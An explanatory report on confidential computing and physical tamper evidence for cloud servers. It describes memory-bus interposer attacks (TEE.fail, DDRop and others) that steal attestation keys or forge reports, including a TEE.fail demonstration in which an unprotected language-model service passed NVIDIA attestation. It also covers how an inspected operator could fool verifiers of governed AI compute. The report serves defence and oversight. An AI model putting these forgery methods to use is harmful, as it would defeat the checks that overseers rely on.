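# Physical tamper evidence for confidential computing servers in large cloud data centers

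## Why confidential computing depends on who can touch the server

Confidential computing processes data so that the people who run the computer cannot read it. Businesses have long encrypted their files on disk and their traffic on the network, but a processor has to work on readable data. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that a prompt encrypted on its way to an AI service sits in memory as plain text once a model starts processing it. On a rented cloud server, the provider can read all of that memory without restriction, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) by ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency.

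Chip makers address this problem with the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that keeps its data encrypted in memory and holds the key where no other software on the machine can reach it. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way (a virtual machine is a computer made of software, and one server can run many). *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines confidential computing as computation in a TEE that is based on hardware and that an outsider can check.

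Confidential computing is designed to protect against hostile software and administrators working from a keyboard. The main chip makers do not promise that it holds against someone who opens the case and attaches a device to the board. The company that runs the data center (the operator) controls physical access to the servers, so it has to address that risk by older means such as inspection, seals, custody records and guards.

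### One request, there and back

Suppose someone asks an AI model about a medical test result, and the service runs under confidential computing in a cloud data center. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*), and smaller providers such as Phala and NEAR AI already sell one.

Before the user's phone sends the question, the server has to identify itself. Code inside the TEE creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which stays inside the TEE and is the only key that can decrypt the message. The processor then signs a report, called an attestation, that contains the public key and a fingerprint of the code now running. The phone checks the attestation and encrypts the question with the public key only if the fingerprint matches code that the user is prepared to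 trust.

The encrypted question may pass through other machines first. In *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential servers, a relay receives the user's network address but cannot read the question, while the machine that decrypts the question receives the relay's address instead of the user's.

Inside the TEE, a small program decrypts the question and hands it to the model, which usually runs on a graphics processor with a confidential mode of its own. ANSSI describes what happens between the main processor and its memory. The processor fetches data and decrypts it with a key specific to that workload, computes on the plain text within the TEE, and encrypts the result again before writing it back. So the memory chips only ever hold encrypted data. (They are also separate parts on the board, and the wires to them are within reach of anyone who has the case open.)

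The answer returns encrypted to a key that the phone holds. The code then discards the question and never writes it anywhere else. The TEE does not enforce this deletion, but attestation lets the user confirm that the server is running this code. In an ordinary service, deletion depends on the provider's policy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models with OpenAI's offer to retain nothing, but a customer cannot check from outside whether either company follows its policy. Miller writes that Phala uses attested code as evidence that it keeps its own no-retention promise.

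### What an attestation proves

The consortium describes attestation as a six-step exchange in which a server answers a challenge with a signed reply. The verifier, which checks the server, opens a secure connection and sends a fresh challenge, typically a random number. The server passes the challenge to a trusted component in its hardware. That component collects evidence about the machine's software and data and signs the evidence and challenge together, and the server returns the result. The verifier checks the signature, compares the evidence with values it already accepts as good, and confirms that the reply contains its challenge, because a reply without it could be a copy of an older one.

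A signature is of little use unless the verifier can tell whose key made it, which a certificate chain makes possible. The chip signs the report with an attestation key that it derives from a secret in its hardware (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The chip maker issues a certificate for that key, and further certificates link it to the maker's root certificate. The verifier already has a copy of the root certificate and checks each signature from the report up to the root. If every signature is valid, the report came from either a genuine processor or someone who has stolen a genuine processor's key.

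The root of trust is the component whose identity and behavior the verifier must assume are correct, because every later check depends on it. *RFC 9334*, the internet engineering community's reference document on attestation, uses the term for parts that produce no evidence about themselves, so somebody else, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for them. The document also applies this assumption to the factory. If a manufacturer generates a key outside the chip and copies it in, the key exists in readable form somewhere along the way. It may be protected at that moment by a sealed-off area of silicon, or by a locked building that few people can enter, so the cryptographic chain can itself depend on physical access control.

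The fingerprint of the code is a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the code changes. Engineers call computing this hash measurement. Measurement identifies the code but does not show whether it is safe. In early November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code at NEAR AI through flaws in its software, including one in a program inside the TEE. According to Miller, the TEE itself worked as intended throughout. Measurement also does not always cover everything that runs. ANSSI concluded in October 2025 that no cloud offering let a customer audit the full startup sequence of a confidential virtual machine, partly because the provider supplies the first code to run and often does not release it for review.

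### Isolation, measurement and custody

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, distinguishes three guarantees that most discussions of TEEs conflate. Isolated execution means the hardware prevents other software from accessing the data. Measurement means a remote user can learn which code and configuration are running. Physical custody means a known party holds the machine and protects it from interference. Chip makers supply isolation and measurement but cannot supply custody, because they no longer have the chip.

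According to ANSSI, an ordinary attestation report contains a hash of the code, the processor model, the firmware version, an identifier unique to the chip, and a signature. It does not include the server's location or owner. The identifier distinguishes one chip from another, but a verifier cannot use it to locate the server without a list of which chips are in which building.

The Ritual engineer uses Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can load it on an Intel TDX server in a basement. The resulting attestation looks exactly like one from a Google data center because no Google signature ties the chip to Google's premises, though Google was reportedly working on such a tie when the engineer wrote. Microsoft and Amazon add their own signatures, but these are the operator's claim about who has custody of the server,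 which the chip itself cannot prove.

A related weakness affects network connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine while the client's checks indicated a legitimate one. Better protocols may fix this. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes attesting the key that the server uses for the current connection. But even a perfect tie would only assure users that they had reached the attested chip, without telling them where it was.

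Isolation and measurement do not hold up without control over who can touch the server. Sakurai notes that an attacker with a device on the wires between processor and memory can extract an Intel machine's attestation key and then sign a report describing any software they choose. Birkholz and colleagues had earlier concluded that, because physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, a verifier may trust a device on its own premises and reject one that belongs to somebody else.

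Sources disagree on whether a TEE should withstand physical attacks on the memory bus. The consortium's 2022 analysis counts monitoring of the memory bus among the basic physical attacks that confidential computing should address, but excludes attacks that require long or invasive access to the hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about one memory-bus attack, still treats attacks of this type as out of scope. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that physical access is exactly the threat these products are meant to counter. He is right about how companies have sold the technology, and ANSSI makes a similar complaint about commercial providers. Buyers still have to plan around Intel's position, because the fix requires redesigning the processor's memory encryption and existing servers will keep the weakness for as long as they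 run.

### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper resistance, such as a welded case, makes interference difficult. Tamper evidence, such as a numbered seal across a lid, lets a later check find traces of interference but does not prevent it. Tamper response makes the device act when it detects interference, typically by erasing its keys.

Tamper evidence depends on people more than the other two do. A broken seal helps only if someone inspects it, and the inspection cannot recover data that has already leaked.

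### Who has to trust whom

In a normal cloud contract, Schneier writes, a trusted execution environment (TEE) separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. The customer trusts the chip maker to have built the processor correctly and kept its signing keys safe. The selling point is that the customer no longer has to trust the operator's administrators with readable data. But the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists control of physical access among the hardware provider's roles, and the chip's attestation doesn't remove that role. The customer therefore still has to trust the operator to keep strangers and its own technicians from opening the machine and adding something to it.

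For most customers, trusting the provider is a reasonable bet. The Ritual engineer cites Dionna Glaze, who worked on the firmware of Google's confidential virtual machines before moving to Apple in 2025, as saying that stealing from customers makes no commercial sense when one whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions. ANSSI advises anyone who fears a targeted attack by their own provider to choose a provider they trust, or to run their own hardware behind their own locks.

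Governed AI compute is AI hardware whose use is subject to rules that an outside party must be able to verify. That party might be a regulator, or treaty inspectors who want to know that a data center is not training a forbidden model. Unlike a commercial customer, it cannot switch to another operator, and the operator it has to check may itself have a reason to tamper. Commercial customers mostly fear that somebody will read their data, but inspectors have at least as much to fear from a forged attestation report, which could list permitted software while the server runs something else.

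Commercial designs generally do not cover that case. Sakurai's scheme, for example, lets an organization certify that a machine is in its custody, but explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines, on the grounds that physical security is the organization's responsibility. That division of responsibility is sensible between a cloud company and its customers, but under governance it would mean relying on the inspected party's word that its machines are physically secure.

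### The stages of a server's life

Custody is also a matter of history. A locked room does not help if somebody altered the server before it arrived, and a server changes hands several times:

1. Board assembly. A factory, often a contractor's, mounts the chips on the board, and an extra or substituted part can enter with the genuine ones.
2. Sealing. Workers close the case and apply any seals and sensors. From here on, whatever is inside is hard to see.
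3. Shipment. Carriers and warehouses hold the machine, out of sight of both the manufacturer and the operator.
4. Admission. The operator compares the delivered machine with its records and signs the keys that let it into service, a step known as provisioning.
5. Operation. The machine handles customers' data in a guarded building, where few people have any reason to open it.
6. Repair. A technician does have a reason. Opening the case breaks the seal legitimately, and a record of the opening cannot by itself distinguish a replaced memory module from an added device.
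7. Disposal. The operator destroys the machine or sells it. A processor that leaves in working order can go on signing genuine reports for its next owner, so anyone who vouched for its location has to withdraw that statement.

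## What an attacker can do with an opened server

In an ordinary server, the memory is on removable circuit boards called DIMMs, which plug into slots beside the processor. An attacker who opens the case can fit a thin circuit board, called an interposer, between a DIMM and its slot to reach the wires that connect the memory to the processor (the memory bus). The data on those wires is encrypted, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers used interposers that cost between about 50 euros and $1,000 to steal secrets from Intel and AMD servers and to forge attestations.

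### Equal data gives equal ciphertext

The memory encryption in these servers is deterministic. Sakurai explains that algorithms such as AES-XTS combine the key, the data and the physical address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text (ciphertext) until the key changes. The same data produces different ciphertexts at different addresses, but an observer can still compare the ciphertexts at a single address over time.

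Suppose a program writes each patient's test result, POSITIVE or NEGATIVE, to address 40. Under the current key, NEGATIVE encrypts to 31 at that address and POSITIVE to 9C. An attacker watching the bus sees 31, 31, 9C, 31 and knows that the third patient's result differs from the others. If the attacker submits a sample they know is negative and sees 31, they can read every result they have recorded without breaking the cipher.

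Cryptographic keys leak in a similar way, because software usually handles a secret number in small pieces, and a small piece has few possible values. For example, a program might process an 8-bit secret two bits at a time, using each pair to pick an entry from a table it has prepared, with four entries numbered 0 to 3. An observer who recognizes the entries by their ciphertexts and sees the program pick 2, 0, 3, 1 can write those numbers in binary (10, 00, 11, 01) and join them to get the secret, 10001101. Real secrets are closer to 256 bits long, but the same method works with more picks to match.

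An attacker can use what they read off the memory bus to steal a signing key. In ECDSA, the signature scheme that Intel uses for attestation, each signature uses a one-time secret number k. If h is the hash of the message, d the private key, and r and s the two parts of the signature, then s = (h + r·d)/k, in arithmetic modulo a public number. An attacker who has read k off the memory bus can rearrange this to d = (s·k − h)/r and compute d, because every value on the right-hand side is known. In the TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues obtained an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

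Chip makers accepted this weakness to protect more memory. As Chuang and colleagues note, Intel's earlier design for PCs did not have it but could protect only 512 MB, whereas the server version was meant to reach 1 TB. A stronger scheme mixes a changing number into every write so that equal data produces different ciphertext each time, but the processor must then track that number for every block of memory. The server designs also lack freshness, a guarantee that memory holds the latest value written to it. If an attacker puts old ciphertext back, the processor decrypts it as though it were current.

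### Three attacks from 2025

Attacks on the memory bus used to look expensive. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues worked out what a protected program was doing from the unencrypted addresses on the bus, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. Chuang and colleagues, citing that paper, put the equipment cost at around $170,000 and say that projects relying on trusted execution environments (TEEs) often dismissed physical attacks as requiring a well-funded laboratory.

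Battering RAM, an attack from the Belgian university KU Leuven, interferes with memory traffic rather than only observing it. It builds on the same group's earlier BadRAM attack, which made two addresses point to the same memory cell so that hostile software could capture and replace a protected program's ciphertext through the second address. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) report in *BadRAM* that the earlier attack costs about $10 and requires access to the DIMM only once. Chip makers responded by checking for duplicate addresses when the server starts, but Battering RAM gets past this check because its interposer creates the duplicates later. KU Leuven says the interposer cost less than 50 euros and an attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard.

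WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive attack on Intel SGX, an older TEE that protects single programs. It extracts the key that signs SGX attestations. Anyone with this key can pass off an unprotected machine as genuine SGX hardware, according to The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025). SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment, bought second-hand, costs less than $1,000. Briefly's summary of that article, under the same title, says that extracting the key takes about 45 minutes.

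Both attacks worked only on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. TEE.fail extended the listening approach to DDR5, which current servers use, again for under $1,000. Intel requires at least eight DIMMs before TDX will run, and the researchers could watch only one of the channels connecting those DIMMs to the processor. They therefore modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel and make the processor fetch it from memory instead of its internal cache. An attacker needs control of the server's software as well as a few minutes with the hardware. A hostile operator already has that control, but a burglar would have to get it separately.

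Schneier quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. That figure probably leaves out the preparation, since SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* says the interposer has to be soldered to the DIMM. An attacker could solder it elsewhere and bring the finished module.

Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on a single Intel-signed program that holds a secret called the Provisioning Certification Key. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine with "UpToDate" status, Intel's rating for a fully trusted system. They used it to approve their own attestation keys, which let them sign any TDX report they liked, on any processor, for code running without a TEE.

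The forgery also worked against AI hardware, because NVIDIA's confidential GPUs rely on a TEE in the host processor. The team took a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. They then ran a language model service that passed NVIDIA's attestation even though it had no TEE protection. An operator under inspection could in principle deceive inspectors the same way.

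AMD's newest server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading a protected machine's encrypted memory. It does not stop an attacker who reads the same ciphertext from the wires, and researchers also recovered signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. In another test, they attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all share one master key, and obtained that key by opening a single machine.

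### A more practical attack in 2026

TEE.fail's equipment was bulky, and it had to slow the memory bus so that old laboratory instruments could keep up. Someone might notice the equipment or the slowdown. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) removed both problems with a compact interposer board that runs at the full speed of DDR5 and takes minutes to install. The parts cost $159 per set in a batch of ten, excluding labor, and the designs are public.

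DDRop exploits the missing freshness guarantee. The interposer makes a memory module discard a write and suppresses the error signal that would alert the processor. The old data stays in place and decrypts normally.

On Intel TDX, an attacker can use DDRop to take over the machine. Trusted firmware keeps encrypted tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach, and it clears every new page of those tables before use. DDRop drops the writes that clear the page, so the page keeps entries the attacker planted earlier. Those entries let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any address in the server.

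The researchers used this access in two ways. First, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original data, so its attestation never changed. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance of working. TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode blocks this attack, but the default mode does not. Second, they started their own virtual machine and overwrote the measurement of its starting code with that of a trusted program. The processor then signed a valid report containing the trusted program's measurement. This attack worked in both the default and cryptographic integrity modes.

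With DDRop, an attacker can forge a report without stealing a key. A genuine processor signs the report with its own key, so a verifier who checks it against a list of stolen keys would find nothing wrong.

| Attack | Memory | Demonstrated on | Cost of parts | Time or access | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under 50 euros | Limited access to the motherboard | Secrets from protected memory |
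| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | About 45 minutes to extract the key | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Three minutes, probably without preparation | Intel's Provisioning Certification Key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | Minutes to install | On TDX, a victim's memory and forged attestations |

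### What the chip makers and ANSSI answered

When the researchers reported Battering RAM to Intel and AMD in early 2025, both companies acknowledged it but said physical attacks were outside their threat models. Arm said the same of its own design, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber. SecurityWeek reported that Intel also pointed to an encryption feature in some Xeon processors as extra protection and urged customers to secure their machines physically.

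TEE.fail did not change these positions, although Intel listed three generations of its server processors that the attack affects. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update (a patch to a processor's internal instructions) can change the encryption engine in existing chips. Some blockchain services have turned instead to location checks and lists of approved processors.

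AMD does defend other products against physical attack. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that the company is building protection for the back of the silicon into its Versal chips. This protection would not stop an interposer, which never touches the silicon, but it suggests that AMD chose to leave physical attackers out of scope for its server products, rather than holding a fixed view of what any chip can be expected to withstand.

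ANSSI's position paper names a malicious cloud provider as an example of a physical attacker, and assumes that such an attacker can read and write memory freely and alter the traffic on any bus. ANSSI concludes that once the threat model includes hardware attacks, stolen keys or replayed data can void every guarantee that remote attestation provides. It still recommends that customers turn on confidential virtual machines where available, as an additional layer of defense, but considers them too weak to stop a targeted attack by a hostile administrator, even one who never opens the case.

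### Memory inside the processor package

All four interposers sit between a DIMM and its slot, so they don't work on a machine without DIMMs. Apple puts the memory of its M-series processors inside the processor package, the sealed unit that holds the chip. Data-center GPUs also carry their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the package. De Meulemeester and Wilke list only two principled countermeasures to these attacks: stronger cryptography and highly integrated memory. They note that integrated memory is inflexible and limited in size, which helps explain why general-purpose servers still use DIMMs.

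Moving the memory into the package makes an attack much harder but probably does not rule it out. A well-equipped attacker can cut the package open and probe the connections inside. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, lists this attack as outside NVIDIA's threat model. Even memory on the processor chip itself can leak. On three Arm chips, an attacker could keep the on-chip memory powered while the rest of the chip lost power, then read its contents without error.

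An attacker who gets inside a GPU package might not need the pattern-matching described above. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the HBM of NVIDIA's H100 is not encrypted, and that its successor, the B100, adds encryption. *CloakLM* (2026) says instead that model weights are unencrypted in HBM on both generations, because encryption would slow every memory access too much, and that access controls keep unauthorized software from reading them. No cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode when *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared, so its memory encryption was hard to test. Until someone tests it, it seems safer to assume that the data is readable.

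A confidential GPU is also vulnerable through its host processor, which usually keeps its memory on DIMMs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out that all the sensitive code and data start out in a virtual machine on the host, and TEE.fail passed NVIDIA's attestation without attacking a GPU's memory. Apple silicon avoids this weakness because the same package holds the main processor, the GPU and the memory they share.

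### What an intrusion leaves behind

De Meulemeester and colleagues name three groups who could install an interposer: insiders such as technicians and contractors with access to the racks, people who handle the hardware in transit or during provisioning, and anyone acting under compulsion from a government. Many of them have a legitimate reason to be near the machine, so a guard at the door will not stop them. Tamper evidence has to work from what they do to the server, and the attacks above imply four things to look for:

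- A short opening of the case. Installation takes minutes, so an inspector who comes once a month and finds the lid closed learns little. Something has to register the opening when it happens, which is the purpose of chassis sensors, or preserve a mark of it, as a seal does.
- A loss of power. Ordinary servers do not allow anyone to remove a DIMM while they are running, so fitting an interposer means a shutdown and a restart. An attacker can hide this in a planned repair, and a check therefore has to compare each outage with the work that was supposed to take place. If the interposer was in place before the server first started, there is no outage to find.
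- An added or altered part. An interposer is visible to someone who removes the DIMM and looks, at least while it is still there. BadRAM is harder to see, because it changes data stored on a small chip that the module already carries. TEE.fail also left the memory running slowly, which software could detect, but DDRop does not.
- A key that stays useful after the part is gone. Once an attacker has copied a TEE.fail key, they can remove the interposer, close the case and forge reports elsewhere. A later inspection of the board would find nothing. The operator or chip maker has to revoke the key on the evidence of the opening alone, and verifiers have to distrust every report that the key has signed since the machine was last known to be intact.

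Unlike TEE.fail, DDRop requires the interposer to stay in the server while the attacker forges a report, at least in its published demonstrations, so a surprise inspection could find it. Inspections that relied only on photographs of the board would have some chance of detecting DDRop but very little chance of detecting TEE.fail.

Some attacks leave none of these traces. *Mior* (2026) describes a way to forge AMD attestation reports purely in software, by redirecting the memory accesses of the security processor that sets up AMD's protections. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the seed from which AMD's Milan generation of server processors derives its attestation keys, also without opening the case. An intact seal on such a server is good evidence that nobody has added an interposer, but an attacker may still have the server's attestation key.

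## Inspecting server boards against reference images

An interposer or an extra chip has to sit somewhere on the board, so an image of the board can reveal it. Electronics factories already photograph and X-ray boards to find manufacturing defects. The same process can catch a deliberately added part if the inspector has a golden reference image, an optical or X-ray image of a board known to be good. Apple, for instance, images the components of its AI servers before sealing them. Even with a good reference, an inspection may miss a part made to look like an ordinary one.

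### How a board inspection works

The inspector first chooses a reference. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020), a review of ways to find implants on circuit boards, lists several options. The simplest is a physical board. A bill of materials lists every part and its position, and a design file also records the copper wiring (the traces) on every layer. Manufacturers have all of these, but customers who buy finished servers often have none.

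Next, the inspector captures images. A camera records only the surface. A single X-ray image shows all the board's layers on top of one another. Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional model, so the inspector can look at one layer at a time. The table below gives Mehta and colleagues' figures for the main methods. The times are for a single image, and a large board may need several.

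| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Detail | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Parts and larger markings | Anything under a part or inside the board | 2–10× magnification | Seconds |
| Optical microscope | Part labels, pins, scratches, surface traces | Anything under a part or inside the board | 12–2,500× magnification | Minutes |
| Structured light (projected patterns) | Height and position of parts | Labels and the identity of parts | About 2.5 micrometers | Minutes |
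| Terahertz imaging | Materials inside plastic packages | Anything behind metal | 2–10× magnification | Minutes |
| X-ray and CT | Inner layers, hidden traces, connections between layers | The identity of parts; some detail beside dense metal | 2–10× magnification | Hours |

Software then aligns the new image with the reference and compares them. *ChangeChip* (Fridman, Rusanovsky and Oren, 2021) describes one such program. The program finds distinctive points that appear in both images, then shifts, rotates and stretches one image until the points coincide. It adjusts the brightness so that both images have the same range of light and dark. Then it compares the five-by-five-pixel window around each pixel with the same window in the reference, and sorts the pixels into 16 groups by how they differ. Finally, it discards the groups that differ least and marks the rest for a human expert.

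The alarm threshold is the point at which the program stops discarding groups. Fridman and colleagues had to set it differently for optical and X-ray images, and they expect other users to retune it for their own equipment.

Software can also compare parts instead of pixels. It recognizes each component in the image, reads its markings, builds a bill of materials and checks it against the official one. This should cope better with small shifts in position. But when Mehta and colleagues tried it, accuracy dropped significantly outside controlled conditions, because lighting, board color and crowded components caused the software to make mistakes.

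An expert looks at each alarm and dismisses the ones with an innocent explanation. If the expert can't explain a difference, the board goes to teardown, where a technician removes and examines the suspicious part, often destroying it.

Many differences have innocent explanations. A factory that runs out of one supplier's capacitor may fit another supplier's equivalent with a different color or height, and the software will then raise an alarm on every board in the batch. Reflections and tall parts photographed from a slightly different angle also cause alarms. Labels do not always show whether a difference is innocent. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes memory cards labeled with the same brand and capacity that contain a variety of chips.

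It is better to keep a list of approved substitute parts, with a reference image for each, than to raise the threshold until those parts stop triggering alarms. With a higher threshold, a small implant might go unnoticed. The list has to stay current, and an attacker who obtains it learns which variations the inspector will accept.

### Who vouches for the reference board

If the reference board contains the implant, every altered board will match it. This could happen if an attacker changed the design before the factory built its first board, or if the factory altered the whole production run and supplied the reference from it.

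Checking a board against its design file is partly independent of the factory if the file comes straight from the designer, though the inspector must then trust the designer. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) explores this approach for electrical measurements, comparing a board's signature with one simulated from a trusted design file instead of one measured on a golden board. Comparing boards from several factories also helps, at least against an attacker who controls only one factory.

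Design records can be wrong even when no one has tampered with the hardware. In 1984, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected diagrams of the equipment in the American embassy in Moscow, and its analysts frequently found that the diagrams did not match the machines suppliers had delivered. An operator that relied on design files alone would have to investigate every such mismatch. An outside inspector is in an even weaker position, because the company under inspection may be the only source of both the boards and the files.

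### Detection rates in published studies

Fridman and colleagues tested their program on 20 pairs of images, 18 optical and two X-ray. It found 87% of the pixels that had changed, and 80% of the pixels it marked were real changes. These figures understate how well it found whole defects, since it marked at least part of every known change. Only one pair produced significant noise. But 20 pairs is a small test, and the team took the optical images with a fixed camera and studio lights.

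More recent work adds machine learning. *RefDiffNet* (Edula, Badwe and Bagade, 2026) describes a small module that compares a board with its reference and highlights the differences before a standard object detector processes the image. The module tracks extra and missing material separately, so a stray patch of copper and a broken trace produce different signals. On a public dataset called DeepPCB, it raised one small detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, from 95.3% to 98.3%. It also improved the other types of detector tested.

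These are good results for manufacturing defects on bare boards, but they are weak evidence that inspection would find deliberate implants on finished ones. The detectors learned from labeled examples of common defects, and an implant may not resemble any of them. Implants can also be designed to avoid detection. In 2020, Mehta and colleagues complained that researchers lacked test boards with implants that ranged from easy to hard to detect, and neither of these studies used such boards. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence what share of well-made implants a board inspection would catch.

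Electrical tests can fill some of the gap. A factory can probe points on the board to measure resistance and capacitance, or run the board and check its outputs. According to Mehta and colleagues, probing finds only implants that affect the measured points, and running the board finds only implants that change the functions being tested. An implant that stays dormant until it receives a signal could pass both tests.

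### Project GUNMAN

Project GUNMAN is the best-documented case of inspectors finding real implants with X-rays. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) reconstructs it from NSA archives and interviews. In 1983, the NSA learned that Soviet intelligence had bugged equipment in another country's embassy. In 1984, the agency replaced the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and brought about 11 tons of old machines and other material back to Maryland.

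Before shipping the replacements, NSA staff also X-rayed and took apart every item and stored the results in a library of standards. When a machine came back from the field, they could compare it with its own earlier record, which is a stronger check than comparing it with another machine of the same model.

About 25 people searched the old equipment, first by eye and then by X-ray, and compared the X-rays with known standards for each item. On July 23, 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits inside a metal bar that looked solid. The next morning, his colleagues argued about whether this was a bug, since some typewriters had memory that could account for extra circuits. They were persuaded that it was because a typewriter had no reason to have so many circuits inside a metal bar.

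Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment had implants, and further searches in Moscow and Leningrad brought the total to 16. The implants had gone undetected for about eight years, recording what people typed and sending it by radio to a Soviet listening post. Soviet intelligence probably installed them while Soviet customs held the typewriters, and NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour per machine.

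The search was expensive and nearly failed. The team used 10,000 sheets of X-ray film at a time when Polaroid made only about 3,000 a year. The technician who found the first implant said he had been lucky and could easily have missed it after looking at so many X-rays.

An earlier inspection, in 1978, missed the implants. The technician assumed that any bug would alter a typewriter's power supply, so he X-rayed only the motor, the switch and a capacitor. According to Maneki, the implants of that time ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. But Maneki also dates the first mains-powered implant to November 1977, so the technician may have happened to choose a typewriter without one. Someone inspecting a server could make the same mistake by imaging only the area around the processor.

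GUNMAN shows that reference X-rays can expose an implant built by a capable state. But conditions were unusually favorable, because the NSA had possession of the machines, months to examine them and no need to return them to service. A cloud provider that receives thousands of servers has to decide much faster whether they have been tampered with.

### Bloomberg's report about Supermicro

On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek claimed that Chinese spies had placed components the size of a grain of rice on motherboards made by Supermicro, a US server company (River Loop Security, 2018). In Bloomberg's account, as retold by Mehta and colleagues, the implants connected to the baseboard management controller (BMC), the small computer that manages a server remotely, and could contact outside computers and prepare the operating system to accept new code. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources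 and said the operation had reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple.

Amazon, Apple and Supermicro all denied the story that malicious chips had been added to Supermicro server boards. BINUS University's *Three Ways to Hack a Printed Circuit Board* (2020) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security also rejected the claim, but the paper itself describes such an attack as quite possible. Nobody has publicly produced an altered Supermicro board or a chip taken from one. Mehta and colleagues treat much of the story as fact, which goes further than the public evidence supports.

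Andrew Huang, the hardware engineer who later wrote the IRIS paper, was skeptical of Bloomberg's report. Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation of how hardware implants and supply chain hacks* (2019) reports his view that implants can look the same as normal components, yet Bloomberg described cunning attackers whose implants were recognizable. This doesn't disprove the report, since attackers sometimes do careless work, but its claim remains unproven after eight years.

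The alleged implants are still a useful test of what each imaging method could find. A camera would catch an extra chip on an empty patch of board. Bloomberg also described implants that resembled signal conditioning couplers, which are common on motherboards, and a camera would probably miss one that replaced a genuine coupler. An X-ray might expose it. Huang notes that X-rays pass almost straight through silicon but show the size of a chip and the fine wires attached to it, and a simple passive part should contain no chip or wires of this kind. Other alleged implants were thin enough to fit between the board's fiberglass layers. Finding one would take X-rays, preferably CT, because nothing would be visible on the surface.

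### Changes that a board image cannot show

An attacker can alter the contents of a genuine chip without changing the board. Firmware is data in a memory chip, and the chip looks the same whatever data it holds. The BadRAM attack changes data of this kind. Board images can't verify firmware, so an operator has to read it out or measure it.

An attacker at the factory could also change the circuits in the silicon. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether inspectors could find such changes in four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, each with smaller features than the last. One team altered each finished chip's design files in ten places, so that the chip differed from its files as if someone had tampered with it in the factory. The other team had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

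The second team milled and etched away the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared each cell, a small standard circuit such as a logic gate, with the design. The chips had about 3.4 million cells in total.

| Chip generation | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
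| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

In all three misses, one logic cell had replaced another. Dirt caused 161 of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that on the 28 nm chip a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells, and suggests that a clean room and better microscopes would improve the results.

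This method destroys the chip, so it cannot clear a server for use. The team also imaged only about one square millimeter of the 28 nm chip. At the same speed, imaging a large, 600-square-millimeter server processor would take about two and a half years, and current processors have much smaller features than 28 nm. Specialized microscopes are faster, but an operator could still examine only a few chips and would have to assume the others were the same.

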